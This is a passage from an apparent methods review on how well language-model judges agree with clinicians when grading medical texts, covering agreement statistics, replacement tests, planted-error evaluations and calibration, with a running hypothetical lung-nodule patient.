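*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found both patterns in general chatbot answers. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, and each pair had one user's vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the individual votes (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30), but their rankings of the systems were close to the users' ranking (tau of 0.89). GPT-6 Luna agreed little with either the votes (kappa of 0.05) or the ranking (tau of 0.17). The kappas are low partly because a single vote is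 a noisy standard, and partly because the judges could declare ties while the sample included only votes with a winner.

More verdicts would not necessarily have made the weakest judge, GPT-6 Luna, reliable. Han and Kim tested up to 100 verdicts for each pair of systems, and in 16 of the 23 clearest comparisons it still didn't reliably pick the users' favourite. Requiring GPT-6 Luna to agree with one of the two better judges removed most of its wrong conclusions, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 comparisons. The two better judges each reached one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error.

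System-level agreement also depends on which systems are in the test. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper about search engines, points out that adding systems of very different quality inflates the rank correlation, because almost any judge can tell a terrible system from an excellent one. A developer choosing between two versions of TrajOnco should therefore test the judge on those two versions.

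Some hospitals may plan to have the judge grade the clear cases and clinicians read the difficult ones. Neither kind of agreement is enough to justify this plan. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a judge's scores can correlate with people's even when the items that are hard for the judge to grade differ from those that are hard for people. The hospital would have to check that the judge is unsure about the cases it gets wrong.

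### Could the judge replace one clinician?

An agreement figure has no built-in threshold for deciding whether a judge is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge matches a group of raters about as well as a member of the group does.

Suppose three clinicians grade 100 assessments. The test compares the grades of one of them, Dr Ames, and those of the judge with the other two clinicians' grades. The judge matches the two at least as well as she does on 85 assessments, and she matches them at least as well as the judge does on 90, with ties counted for both. The test then subtracts an allowance from her share because a clinician's time costs more than a judge's. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, so the judge has to score significantly more than 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Its score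 of 0.85 is significantly higher (t = 3.0), so it "wins" against Dr Ames despite scoring slightly lower than she did. The developer repeats this for the other two clinicians, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the clinicians.

An allowance of 0.2 seems too generous for a safety criterion. Suppose three clinicians each flag ten of 100 assessments as unsafe, including six that all three flag and four that neither of the others does. A judge that never flags anything does at least as well as any one clinician on 94 assessments, and that clinician does at least as well as the judge on 96, so this useless judge easily passes the basic test. Calderon and colleagues describe a modification for unbalanced grades, which a developer would need here. Lowering the allowance to 0.1 makes the test stricter, but a judge then typically needs 100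 to 150 items to pass, about twice as many as with 0.2.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version for raters who each grade only part of the sample, as busy clinicians often do. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human grades each, swaps one grade per item for the judge's, and measures how the agreement changes. The judge passes if we can be confident that the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%. In the example above, the clinicians' chance-corrected agreement is 0.56, so their disagreement is 0.44 and agreement can drop by at most a tenth of that, or about 0.04. Swapping in grades from the judge that never flags anything lowers agreement to about 0.25, so that judge fails.

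Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which contained risk assessments. The models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough, although yes-or-no grades need more. The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree, because the acceptable drop grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The researchers therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

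A judge can pass the test on one dimension and fail it on another, so a developer should run the test separately for each dimension. When Calderon and colleagues tested models from 2024 on images of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

### Consensus and truth

All these methods treat the clinicians' shared opinion as the standard, but clinicians can agree and still be wrong, as the two specialists who read Cedar's rationales often were. A judge that copied them would pass a replacement test while approving the same errors. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the judge limits every test that relies on human grades. High marks from clinicians also don't guarantee good prediction, as the ratings in *TRIAGE* showed.

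For some criteria, the patient's record can show whether a grade is correct, and the developer should correct a grade that contradicts the record even if most of the clinicians gave it. If the developer rechecks only the assessments on which the judge and the clinicians differ, the corrections can only raise the judge's agreement with the clinicians. Rechecking a random sample of the assessments on which they agree as well would reveal some of the errors they share.

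Other criteria have no single right answer. One clinician may find "referral to a respiratory clinic" specific enough as a next step for Mr Hale, while another wants the name of a test, and both may have good reasons. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lists many studies that reduced human ratings to one label per item before comparing them with a judge's ratings. If the label was decided by two votes to one, a judge that agrees with the minority is marked wrong. Keeping the individual grades lets the developer distinguish these cases from those in which the judge disagrees with all three clinicians.

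## Agreement on facts, completeness and time

A patient's record can settle many disputes about correctness, completeness and use of time, so a judge should be most likely to match clinicians on these three dimensions. The published test closest to a risk assessment uses summaries of patients' records. Other tests use answers to patients' questions, descriptions of how a disease progresses, and timelines of a hospital stay.

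### Summaries of patients' records

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested judges on summaries that language models had written for doctors about to see a patient. Each summary covered three to five earlier visits. Seven physicians had graded the summaries with the PDSQI-9, a version of the PDQI-9 scale adapted to AI-written text. Eight of its nine items use a scale from 1 to 5 and cover whether the summary cites its sources and is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised (it draws the facts together). The ninth is a yes-or-no question about stigmatising language.

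Like the physicians, the judges received the notes, the summary, the instrument and the specialty of the doctor who would read the summary. The researchers developed the judges on 160 summaries and tested them on the other 40. For each item, they compared the physicians' median score with the median of seven runs of the judge. The best judge was o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which reached an ICC of 0.818. GPT-4o reached 0.730. Replacing one physician with o3-mini did not significantly change the group's ICC.

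The 0.818 is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. It is a consistency ICC, so it ignores constant leniency. It also describes the reliability of the two sets of scores averaged together. For two raters, the single-rater value is

0.818 / (2 − 0.818) = 0.69.

Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike the ICC, counts generous scoring as disagreement, was similar at 0.68. The choice of statistic mattered much more for Mixtral 8×22B, which typically scored one point higher than the physicians. Its ICC of 0.733 was as good as GPT-4o's, but its alpha was only 0.43, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o. A developer who compared only the two models' ICCs would miss Mixtral's leniency.

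Croxford and colleagues also calculated one ICC for all the items together. If most summaries are easy to read but few are well synthesised, a judge can raise this ICC just by scoring readability high and synthesis low. The ICC of 0.818 is therefore not an estimate of agreement on accuracy or thoroughness. The paper also compares o3-mini with GPT-4o item by item, and o3-mini was closer to the physicians on almost all of them. Agreement improved most for citing, organisation and synthesis, and notably for thoroughness. A grader has to compare the summary with the notes to score most of these well, so o3-mini may have done more of this comparison than GPT-4o.

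In one of the paper's examples, a summary presented events in chronological order but misplaced one of them, and the physicians' median score for organisation was 3. Working alone, o3-mini also gave a 3 and mentioned the "mis-timed assertion". When several copies of o3-mini discussed the same summary, two praised the chronological order and gave a 5, and the copy in charge accepted their score. The date order is visible from the summary alone, but finding the misplaced event requires checking the notes.

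This task is close to grading the summary in a risk assessment, and the judge had the record. But the notes were short, with a median of about 5,800 tokens in the test set, compared with 26,400 for the lung cancer cases in Zeng and colleagues' sample, and none of the summaries had to support a risk estimate. Agreement was lower on a second task with another hospital's notes, in which the judge graded 31 lists of patients' current problems, each drawn from a single progress note. Its ICC was 0.710, even though it had a reference list for comparison.

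### Accuracy and completeness in eye care

In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) report agreement separately for each quality. Their study was mainly about reading level. Four language models answered 400 questions that people had posted under YouTube videos about eye conditions. Each model used four prompts, which produced 6,400 answers. An ophthalmologist wrote a reference answer to every question. Two other models graded the answers against the references, and a third settled their disagreements.

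An answer counted as accurate if it contained nothing clinically wrong and did not contradict the reference. Completeness had three grades, depending on whether the answer addressed none, some or all of the medical questions in the comment. Empathy also had three grades, and the top one required the answer to explicitly acknowledge the person's feelings. The ophthalmologist and a resident (a doctor in specialist training) each graded 640 of the answers. The table shows the kappas.

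| | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |

The judge agreed with each doctor on accuracy more than the doctors agreed with each other. It agreed with them less on completeness, where it gave higher scores than the ophthalmologist. Agreement with experts also varied by criterion in the audit by Pakull and colleagues, and the judges scored accuracy and brevity too high. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's leniency separately for each criterion.

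The accuracy result has two weaknesses. The ophthalmologist who graded the answers had also written the references that the judge used, which probably raised agreement between the two. The sample also had a far higher proportion of errors than the full set, because the researchers filled about half of it with answers the judge had rejected, and the judge had rejected only 296 of the 6,400 answers. This is a sensible way to measure kappa, but it doesn't show how many errors the judge would miss in ordinary use.

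A rough calculation shows how large that number could be. The judge and the ophthalmologist disagreed on 67 of the 640 answers. If half of those were errors the judge had accepted, about one in ten of the accepted answers in the sample was wrong. At that rate, the 6,104 answers the judge accepted overall would include about 600 errors, while the 296 it rejected would include about 260. The judge would have caught only 30% of the errors, despite a kappa of almost 0.8. The true split of the disagreements may be more favourable, but anyone planning to rely on such a judge needs to know that split.

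The task in this study differs greatly from risk prediction. The answers were short and there was no patient record. An answer was "complete" if it dealt with the questions in the comment, but whoever writes Mr Hale's assessment has no list of questions to answer.

### Three results on time

In *TIMER*, Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models answer questions about records that span several years. When asked about the trend in a patient's weight over the past year, a model described a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg and gave both dates, but it used the wrong period, and the patient had since lost weight. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the record and a reference answer, and marked each answer for correctness and completeness.

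Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, had judges and neurologists grade texts about rare diseases, including how precisely each text described the timing of symptoms. In *CliniCIRCA*, a judge and human annotators checked the dates that a system had assigned to events in hospital documents. The three results look very different:

| Study | What the comparison covered | Agreement |
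|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Ranking of models by the quality of their answers | Correlation of 0.94 for correctness and 0.89 for completeness |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Temporal precision of 72 texts | Correlation of 0.34 to 0.39 |
| *CliniCIRCA* | Dates of 15,891 events | Kappa of 0.62 |

The first result, from Cui and colleagues, is a system-level correlation between each model's average score from the judge and its average rank from clinicians. They list five models, but the reported correlations of 0.94 and 0.89 are the values that six models would give if one or two neighbouring pairs swapped places. The models ranged from GPT-4 to MPT-7B, a small and much weaker model, so most of the order was easy to get right. The comparison also used an older set of doctors' questions instead of the researchers' new questions about change over time. Most of the older questions asked for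 a fact from the record, and more than half concerned the last quarter of the patient's history. The near-perfect correlations are therefore weak evidence that the judge can grade a single answer, and they barely test how well it grades the use of time.

### Five dimensions in rare diseases

Ahmed and colleagues compared grades text by text. They wrote 36 scenarios about three pairs of easily confused neuromuscular diseases. GPT-4.1 responded to each scenario twice, once from memory and once with a database of facts linked to published sources. Neurologists graded the 72 texts from 1 to 5 on five dimensions without knowing which version they were reading. One dimension, temporal precision, measured whether a text gave specific time windows, such as the age at which boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk.

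GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, all far behind current models, graded the same texts twice, once with the text alone and once with a report on whether each cited paper existed and was relevant. The table gives the rank correlations between these judges' average scores and the neurologists'.

| Dimension | 72 texts, without citation report | 72 texts, with citation report | 47 gradings by two experienced neurologists, with citation report |
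|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Actionability | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Temporal precision | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Safety for non-specialists | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Completeness | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The last two columns differ mainly in who did the grading. For the 72 texts, a first-year trainee graded all of them and a senior neurologist graded 36, so half had only the trainee's grade. The last column combines the same neurologist's 36 gradings with 11 by a specialist in these diseases. The judges' agreement on completeness was 0.12 by one comparison and 0.32 by the other, so a single figure for "agreement with clinicians" would be misleading.

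The two experienced neurologists also disagreed with each other. On the 11 texts that both had graded, their scores correlated at 0.60 for temporal precision, 0.34 for completeness and −0.09 for safety. Eleven texts are too few for a precise estimate, but the judges' 0.32 on completeness may be close to what another neurologist would achieve. However, the judges scored completeness much higher in that comparison, averaging 4.4 against the neurologists' 3.4.

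Ahmed and colleagues suggest that judges do best on temporal precision because ages and time windows are "surface-level textual features" that they can recognise without clinical expertise. This is plausible, but it limits how far the result applies to risk assessments. The texts described diseases rather than patients, and the judges had no record to check dates against. By this definition, "stable since June 2021" in Mr Hale's second assessment is precise, even though it is false.

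### Dates checked against the document

The grading in *CliniCIRCA* is closer to the criteria for use of time in Mr Hale's rubric, because the graders compared each date with the patient's own discharge summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted events from 52 discharge summaries of patients with a psychiatric diagnosis and gave each event an exact date, an approximate date, or a label such as "before admission". A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the results. Human annotators, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, checked all 15,891 events.

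The annotators found 608 errors of time and the judge found 602, but many of these were different errors. In 175 cases, the annotators found that the system had dated something it should have labelled "before admission". Most of these were medications that the patient was already taking at home, which the system had dated to the day of admission. The judge missed 169 of the 175. Its total was still close to the annotators' because it recorded about 200 errors that they had not, mostly arguable ones about the limits of a date range or a date that was too vague.

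A wrong start date could matter in a risk assessment. Suppose Mr Hale has used an inhaler since 2016, but the assessment gives the start date as February 2024. A stable, long-standing treatment would then look like a response to new symptoms at about the time a nodule appeared on his scan.

The judge did well on all other errors of time. The published figures imply that it flagged roughly nine in ten of those the annotators found. Its kappa for time was 0.62 and its AC1 was 0.97, but neither figure shows that the judge missed nearly all mistakes of one type. Developers can find such a gap only if they record the type of each error.

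When the judge graded prose summaries made from the corrected timelines, it had the opposite problem and flagged too many errors. It flagged 262, 257 of them about time, and the annotators upheld only 39. One summary accounted for 100 of these flags, and the annotators upheld 5 of them. The judge still ranked the summaries by number of errors much as the annotators did, with a correlation of 0.77, so it could help decide which summaries a person should read first. The annotators worked from the judge's list of errors, so this part of the study gives little evidence of how many errors the judge missed.

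The discharge summaries averaged about 1,800 words and each described one hospital stay. Checking a date in Mr Hale's record could mean comparing entries several years apart.

### Finding the evidence and deciding what matters

The need to search the record for errors and omissions could explain much of this pattern. A judge can give credit for a date in an assessment without opening the record. To notice a missing event or a wrong date, it has to search the record for an entry that the assessment may not mention. TrajOnco's judge had no record, so it could only give credit for the dates it saw.

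Ahmed and colleagues' results with and without a citation report provide a direct test of this idea. Without the report, the judges gave the texts written from memory 4.34 out of 5 for verifiability, although these contained no usable citations, and gave the texts with real citations 4.59. Once they had the report, the judges could apply the criterion. The scores were 1.38 and 4.65, and agreement among the three judges rose from none (an alpha of −0.09) to almost complete (0.89). The report contained nothing about omissions, and the correlation for completeness stayed at 0.12.

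Across the 72 texts, the judges' verifiability scores correlated slightly less with the neurologists' scores when the judges had the report, even though it gave them better evidence. One reason may be that the trainee thought common knowledge needed no citations and marked some texts down for including them.

Research on clinical summaries also fits the explanation. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a panel of language models could reliably reproduce physicians' verdicts when checking facts in summaries. Checking a summary for a given fact is much easier than working out from a long record what was left out.

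The eye-care study doesn't fit that explanation. The comment and the answer were short and both in the prompt, so the judge had very little text to search, yet agreement was still lowest on completeness. The two doctors also agreed less on completeness than on accuracy. It was probably hard to decide how much an answer must contain to have "addressed" a question. The experienced neurologists' weak correlation on completeness suggests a similar problem, since one expert may want a detail included that another considers unimportant.

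Search failures alone also don't easily explain the errors that the judge missed in *CliniCIRCA*. The documents were short, and the judge missed almost every error of one type but few of the others. If it had been overlooking entries, its misses should have been spread over all types. The admission date is a plausible date for a drug on the admission list, and the judge seems to have accepted it where the clinicians applied a stricter rule. The study can't show whether the judge would notice missing events, because the annotators found only one missing event in all 52 timelines, a patient's date of birth.

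These problems need different remedies. If the judge can't find the evidence, a shorter extract or a list of required facts should help. If it applies the wrong rule, the rubric has to state the right one, for example that a long-term drug counts as an old treatment unless the record gives a recent start date. If clinicians disagree about which facts matter, they have to settle that before anyone can measure the judge.

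A developer can find out which problem dominates by having specialists agree on the required facts for 100 patients and grade the assessments against them. The judge then grades completeness three times: with the full record, with only the relevant entries, and with the specialists' list. If the judge's agreement with the specialists rises sharply in the second round, the main problem was finding the relevant entries. If it rises only in the third, the main problem was identifying which entries the specialists considered essential.

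## Agreement on reasoning, actionability and safety

A grader with every relevant entry still has to decide whether the reasoning is sound, whether the next step suits the patient and whether the assessment could cause harm. Language model judges have agreed closely with clinicians on some of these tasks and poorly on others. Much of the difference seems to come from how many of these decisions the grading instructions settle in advance.

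### Patients' questions about surgery

The most favourable result comes from Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*. Patients at two Mayo Clinic sites asked an AI assistant about their operations, for example about fasting, medication or recovery. The study covers 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians independently put each exchange into one of four categories and settled their disagreements by discussion:

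- a question the assistant was meant to handle, answered well
- a question it was meant to handle, answered badly or not at all
- a question outside its remit, such as one about insurance, properly declined
- a question outside its remit, answered anyway

The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. It passed 35 of the 357 replies that the physicians considered wrong (10%) and rejected 50 of the 928 that they accepted (5%).

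The judge's instructions left few questions open. It followed the physicians' decision tree, first deciding whether the question was within the assistant's remit and only then whether the reply was right. It could check replies, such as those about fasting, against the hospital's approved guidance. The prompt contained worked examples and rules for borderline cases, such as emergency symptoms. Two physicians wrote 132 practice questions to find cases where the judge went wrong, and the researchers refined the prompt before using it on real patients.

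A hospital could make part of actionability similarly easy to grade by writing down its referral rules. If the rules require a respiratory referral within two weeks for a new solid nodule of this size, the judge only has to check whether Mr Hale's assessment recommends one. Without such a rule, agreement may be much lower. In Ahmed and colleagues' rare-disease study, the judges' correlation with neurologists on actionability was between 0.12 and 0.61.

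Although both used the same rules, the judge required more specific advice than the physicians did. Only the judge rejected 50 of the replies. Half of these were relevant but didn't address the patient's precise question. Another ten gave generic or overcautious emergency advice, typically sending patients to the emergency services without dealing with the symptom they asked about. Some patients might agree with the judge's stricter grading.

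The study's main limits are that it comes from a single health system and that the judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge may therefore have accepted mistakes that this model tends to make.

### German exam questions

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German exam-style questions, each with one gap to fill. Five language models filled the gaps, and ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect. In the marking guide's example, a question about the vitamin needed for blood clotting, "phylloquinone", the chemical name of vitamin K, is correct, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague.

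Nine language-model judges marked the same answers. All ten physicians had marked the answers to 200 of the questions. On these, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority view, while a physician reached an average of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. This comparison is fair because both figures compare one grader with a majority. The average kappa between two individual physicians was lower, at 0.612.

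The margins of error for 0.694 and 0.709 overlap, but Philipp and colleagues note that this doesn't establish equivalence. The judge's true kappa could plausibly be as low as 0.62. The other eight judges scored between 0.33 and 0.62, so the result supports only that judge, not the method in general. Four of the five judges that marked their own answers also rated them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did.

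Physicians and judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed most closely with the physicians, marked all 19,000 answers.

This looks like a lack of caution, although the instructions may be partly responsible. The prompt described the judges as medically knowledgeable and allowed them to abstain only for lack of knowledge. The difference also makes the comparison of kappas slightly unfair to the judge, because the calculation leaves out abstentions. Physicians could skip the answers they were least sure of, while the judge's kappa includes its verdicts on difficult answers.

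A judge grading risk assessments might never use the option "not enough evidence". A developer can test this by deleting the 2021 scan from Mr Hale's record and asking the judge whether his nodule is new. An answer of yes or no would then be a guess. MedQADE can't show how judges would handle a gap in a record, because its questions test medical knowledge and don't involve patients.

### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

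Williams and colleagues gave their judges a much more open task. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions they might ask a clinician, and five language models and a local clinician answered each one. For 524 questions, six Rwandan doctors graded the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including logical reasoning, the likelihood and severity of harm, understanding of local conditions, and demographic bias. Two doctors scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. The judges received the criteria and four worked examples, but no detailed Rwandan guidelines.

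The 4 matches that the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, achieved on these criteria may overstate its agreement with the doctors. Williams and colleagues counted a match if the judge's expected score on a criterion was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the doctors'. A judge could meet that standard while giving low scores to different answers than the doctors did, which matters for a safety criterion because the hospital needs to know which answers are dangerous.

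The judges failed most clearly on demographic bias, which they almost never reported. They did not fail in the same way on understanding of local conditions, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda does not obviously explain the problem. Williams and colleagues suggest that a more detailed prompt might narrow the gap between judges and doctors, but they didn't test one.

Bias can also be invisible in a single assessment. Suppose a system recommends a respiratory referral for Mr Hale, but a repeat scan in three months for a patient with the same record who needs an interpreter. Each assessment has a plausible rationale, so a grader who reads only one may find nothing wrong. A developer can look for such bias by changing one detail in a record that has no bearing on the risk, generating a new assessment and comparing the two. Sex would be a poor choice for lung cancer, because the PanCan model legitimately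 uses it.

Few researchers have checked judges for this problem. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. Of these, 36 report no test for bias, and only one tested for demographic bias.

The judges' grades also depended on language. When Williams and colleagues moved from English to Kinyarwanda, GPT-5 became harsher and MedGemma, Google's medical model, became more lenient. *HealMed* (2026) reports a similar problem in Asian languages, based on 45 answers per language. Its judge agreed well with medical experts in Thai (a concordance of 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all in Japanese (0.11). In Chinese, it scored safety about half a point lower than the experts did on a five-point scale, so judges are not always too lenient on safety. A hospital therefore has to test its judge in the language of its assessments.

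### Reasoning in hospital notes

Some evidence on grading clinical reasoning comes from small models that Schaye and colleagues trained to score residents' notes. The results may not carry over to AI-written text or to general models that are prompted rather than trained for the task.

On 155 new notes at the first hospital, these models identified notes with the lowest grade for listing possible diagnoses (AUROC 0.87) and notes with the highest (0.89). They were worse at identifying notes with the grade in between, with an AUROC of only 0.57 during development. For identifying notes with fully explained reasoning, the AUROC fell from 0.85 at the first hospital to 0.75 at the second.

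At the second hospital, a simpler program graded the lists of diagnoses better than the language model did. It picked out the diagnoses and any words that ranked them, then gave a note 0 for fewer than two diagnoses, 1 for two or more without an explicit ranking, and 2 for two or more with one. Since such a simple rule works this well, the score must depend largely on the visible form of the reasoning. Language models readily produce ranked lists with explanations, so most AI-written rationales would probably score well whether or not their reasoning was right. Schaye and colleagues intend their models for low-stakes feedback to trainees, where an occasional wrong grade does little harm.

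It is easier to grade whether reasoning is right when there is an expert's reasoning to compare it with. In *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models score 3,333 diagnoses for 300 patients at a South African hospital. Two specialists studied each patient's record, agreed on a diagnosis and wrote down their reasoning, as described in a companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026). The jury compared each AI-written diagnosis and its reasoning with the specialists'.

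The specialists had also scored some of the AI diagnoses, and the jury's scores were closer to theirs than a second human panel's were. This is good evidence that judges can apply an expert's answer, but weaker evidence that they can grade reasoning separately, because the scores for diagnosis and reasoning correlated at 0.85. The jury may have given high marks for reasoning mainly when the diagnosis was right. Mr Hale's assessment contains no diagnosis to match, and two specialists could reasonably disagree about how much his weight loss matters.

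### Serious errors behind a good average

An average agreement figure counts a clumsy sentence and a missed emergency equally. Suppose ten of the 357 wrong replies in Collaco and colleagues' study had failed to send a patient with dangerous symptoms for urgent care. The judge passed 35 wrong replies, which could include all ten or none. Its agreement would be 93.1% and its kappa 0.852 in both cases. The researchers analysed the 50 acceptable replies that the judge rejected, but not the 35 wrong ones it passed. They leave rare, serious failures to future work.

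A random sample may need to be very large to show that a judge reliably catches serious errors. The judge has to catch 59 out of 59 serious errors before we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of them. If one assessment in 200 contains a serious error, clinicians would have to read almost 12,000 assessments to find 59.

Planting errors is much cheaper. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six judges on AI agents that looked up results and placed orders in a simulated hospital record. She took correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. The judges graded the correct and faulty runs separately. Her measure of how well a judge distinguishes them is

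Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n,

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the correct one. If a judge flags only the faulty run in 60 of 100 pairs and only the correct run in 5, Δ is 0.55. A judge that flags everything scores 0.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. For errors that left the answer unchanged, Δ was about zero. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had received from the record, Δ rose to about 0.8 for these errors, and false alarms fell to 6–8%.

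A judge's detection rate for the most dangerous errors is misleading without its false alarm rate. Judges that saw the agent's actions but not the data missed none of these errors, but they flagged about 40% of the correct runs. Judges that saw the data missed 3% to 8% of the most dangerous errors, depending on their instructions and on whether they saw the agent's reasoning. There were only 12 such errors, and no clinician had reviewed the severity ratings. MedGemma was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses, so a medical model isn't necessarily the safer choice.

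Showing the judges the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. A risk assessment always comes with a rationale, so it may be worth having the judge check the facts against the record before showing it the rationale.

The same method would work for risk assessments. A developer could start with the original assessment of Mr Hale and make copies that each contain one dangerous error.

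One copy could contain false reassurance. Suppose the February 2024 scan is missing from the record, and the assessment gives a risk of 1% because "the latest CT scan showed no nodule". That matches the record, but the latest scan in it is almost three years old. A safe assessment would point this out and give a much less confident estimate.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and had four language models reply. Four judges then decided whether each reply showed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50 replies, the judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges approved. Agreement among several judges therefore does not reliably rule out false reassurance.

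The size of the problem is uncertain. The two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.47), and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second clinician. Some of the shortened messages also ended mid-word or were requests for help with administrative tasks, where uncertainty about a diagnosis is irrelevant.

Another copy could recommend a test unsuited to the patient, such as a needle biopsy through the chest wall. This is a reasonable next step for many people with a suspicious nodule, but Mr Hale's emphysema makes it more likely to cause a collapsed lung. The recommendation could still pass a general criterion for actionability, because it names a specific test and a finding that justifies it. To notice the risk, the judge has to connect the biopsy with the entry about his emphysema, a separate condition from the nodule.

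A third copy could omit a red flag, a symptom that calls for urgent action. For example, Mr Hale's entry for January 2024 might also mention that he had coughed up blood, while the assessment describes only a chest infection. Nothing in the assessment would look wrong, and judges tend to miss omissions, so this may be the hardest error for them to catch.

The developer should report the judge's misses separately for each type of error, along with its false alarms on the correct versions. A judge that catches 95% of wrong dates but only 40% of missed red flags could have a good average and still be unsafe to rely on.

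### Clinicians miss errors too

A judge that misses serious errors may still be better than the clinician it would replace. Rouillard and colleagues report that the models in their jury were less likely than the second human panel to make severe scoring errors. Williams and colleagues point out that a judge may disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth.

The South African result supports this reply only in part. The second panel rescored 30 diagnoses, and even a grader with no severe errors in 30 could have a true severe-error rate of almost 10%. The panel also received only the AI's text and the first panel's conclusions, with no information about the patients. This made the comparison with the jury fair, but doctors who can read the patient's record might catch more errors.

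The experts who set the standard can also be wrong. Bassett and colleagues asked senior panels to re-examine 20 cases on which the specialists and the AI models disagreed most, and the results favoured the models. A judge that used the specialists' answers as its reference would have marked some good diagnoses as wrong.

To settle the question for risk assessments, researchers would need to compare how well judges and practising clinicians catch the same serious errors. A senior panel with the full record and plenty of time would first confirm which assessments contain a serious error. The judge and a separate group of clinicians would then grade all the assessments with the same record and rubric, without knowing the panel's decisions. The clinicians should work at their normal pace, so that the results reflect what they would catch in routine practice.

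Such a study would have to be large. If clinicians miss 20% of serious errors and the judge misses 10%, and their misses are unrelated, the study needs about 200 errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The errors should be fairly rare in the sample, because clinicians who find one in every second assessment will search harder than usual. If one assessment in ten contains a serious error, the study needs 2,000 assessments. One clinician spending ten minutes on each would need about 330 hours to read them all.

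The study should also count the errors that both the judge and the clinicians miss. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both, so a hospital gains a great deal by using the two together. If they miss the same errors, the judge adds nothing to the clinicians' check.

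## Comparing the scores with what happened to the patients

A senior panel with the full record can confirm that an assessment misdates a scan, but not that Mr Hale's risk was 20%. The only way to test that number is against outcomes, and one patient's outcome is very weak evidence.

Suppose one system gives him a 20% chance of a diagnosis within the year and another gives him 4%. A diagnosis would be modest evidence for the first estimate, because it is five times as likely under that estimate. If he is not diagnosed, the result is almost no evidence for the second estimate, because it is only 1.2 times as likely under that one (96% against 80%).

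Outcomes in a group of 100 similar patients can distinguish a 20% risk from a 4% risk. If the risk is 20%, about 20 of them will have cancer, and any count from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. If it is 4%, the plausible range is 1 to 8. A count of 5 would leave little doubt that 20% was too high.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration extends this comparison to the whole range of estimates. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an analyst sorts the patients into bins by estimated risk, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between estimates and outcomes:

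ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average estimate in bin b − share with the outcome in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of patients in a bin and N is the total number of patients. Suppose a system estimates a 5% risk of cancer for 80 patients, and 4 of them have it. It estimates a 50% risk for another 20 patients, and 6 of them have it. The observed rates are 5% and 30%, so the gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

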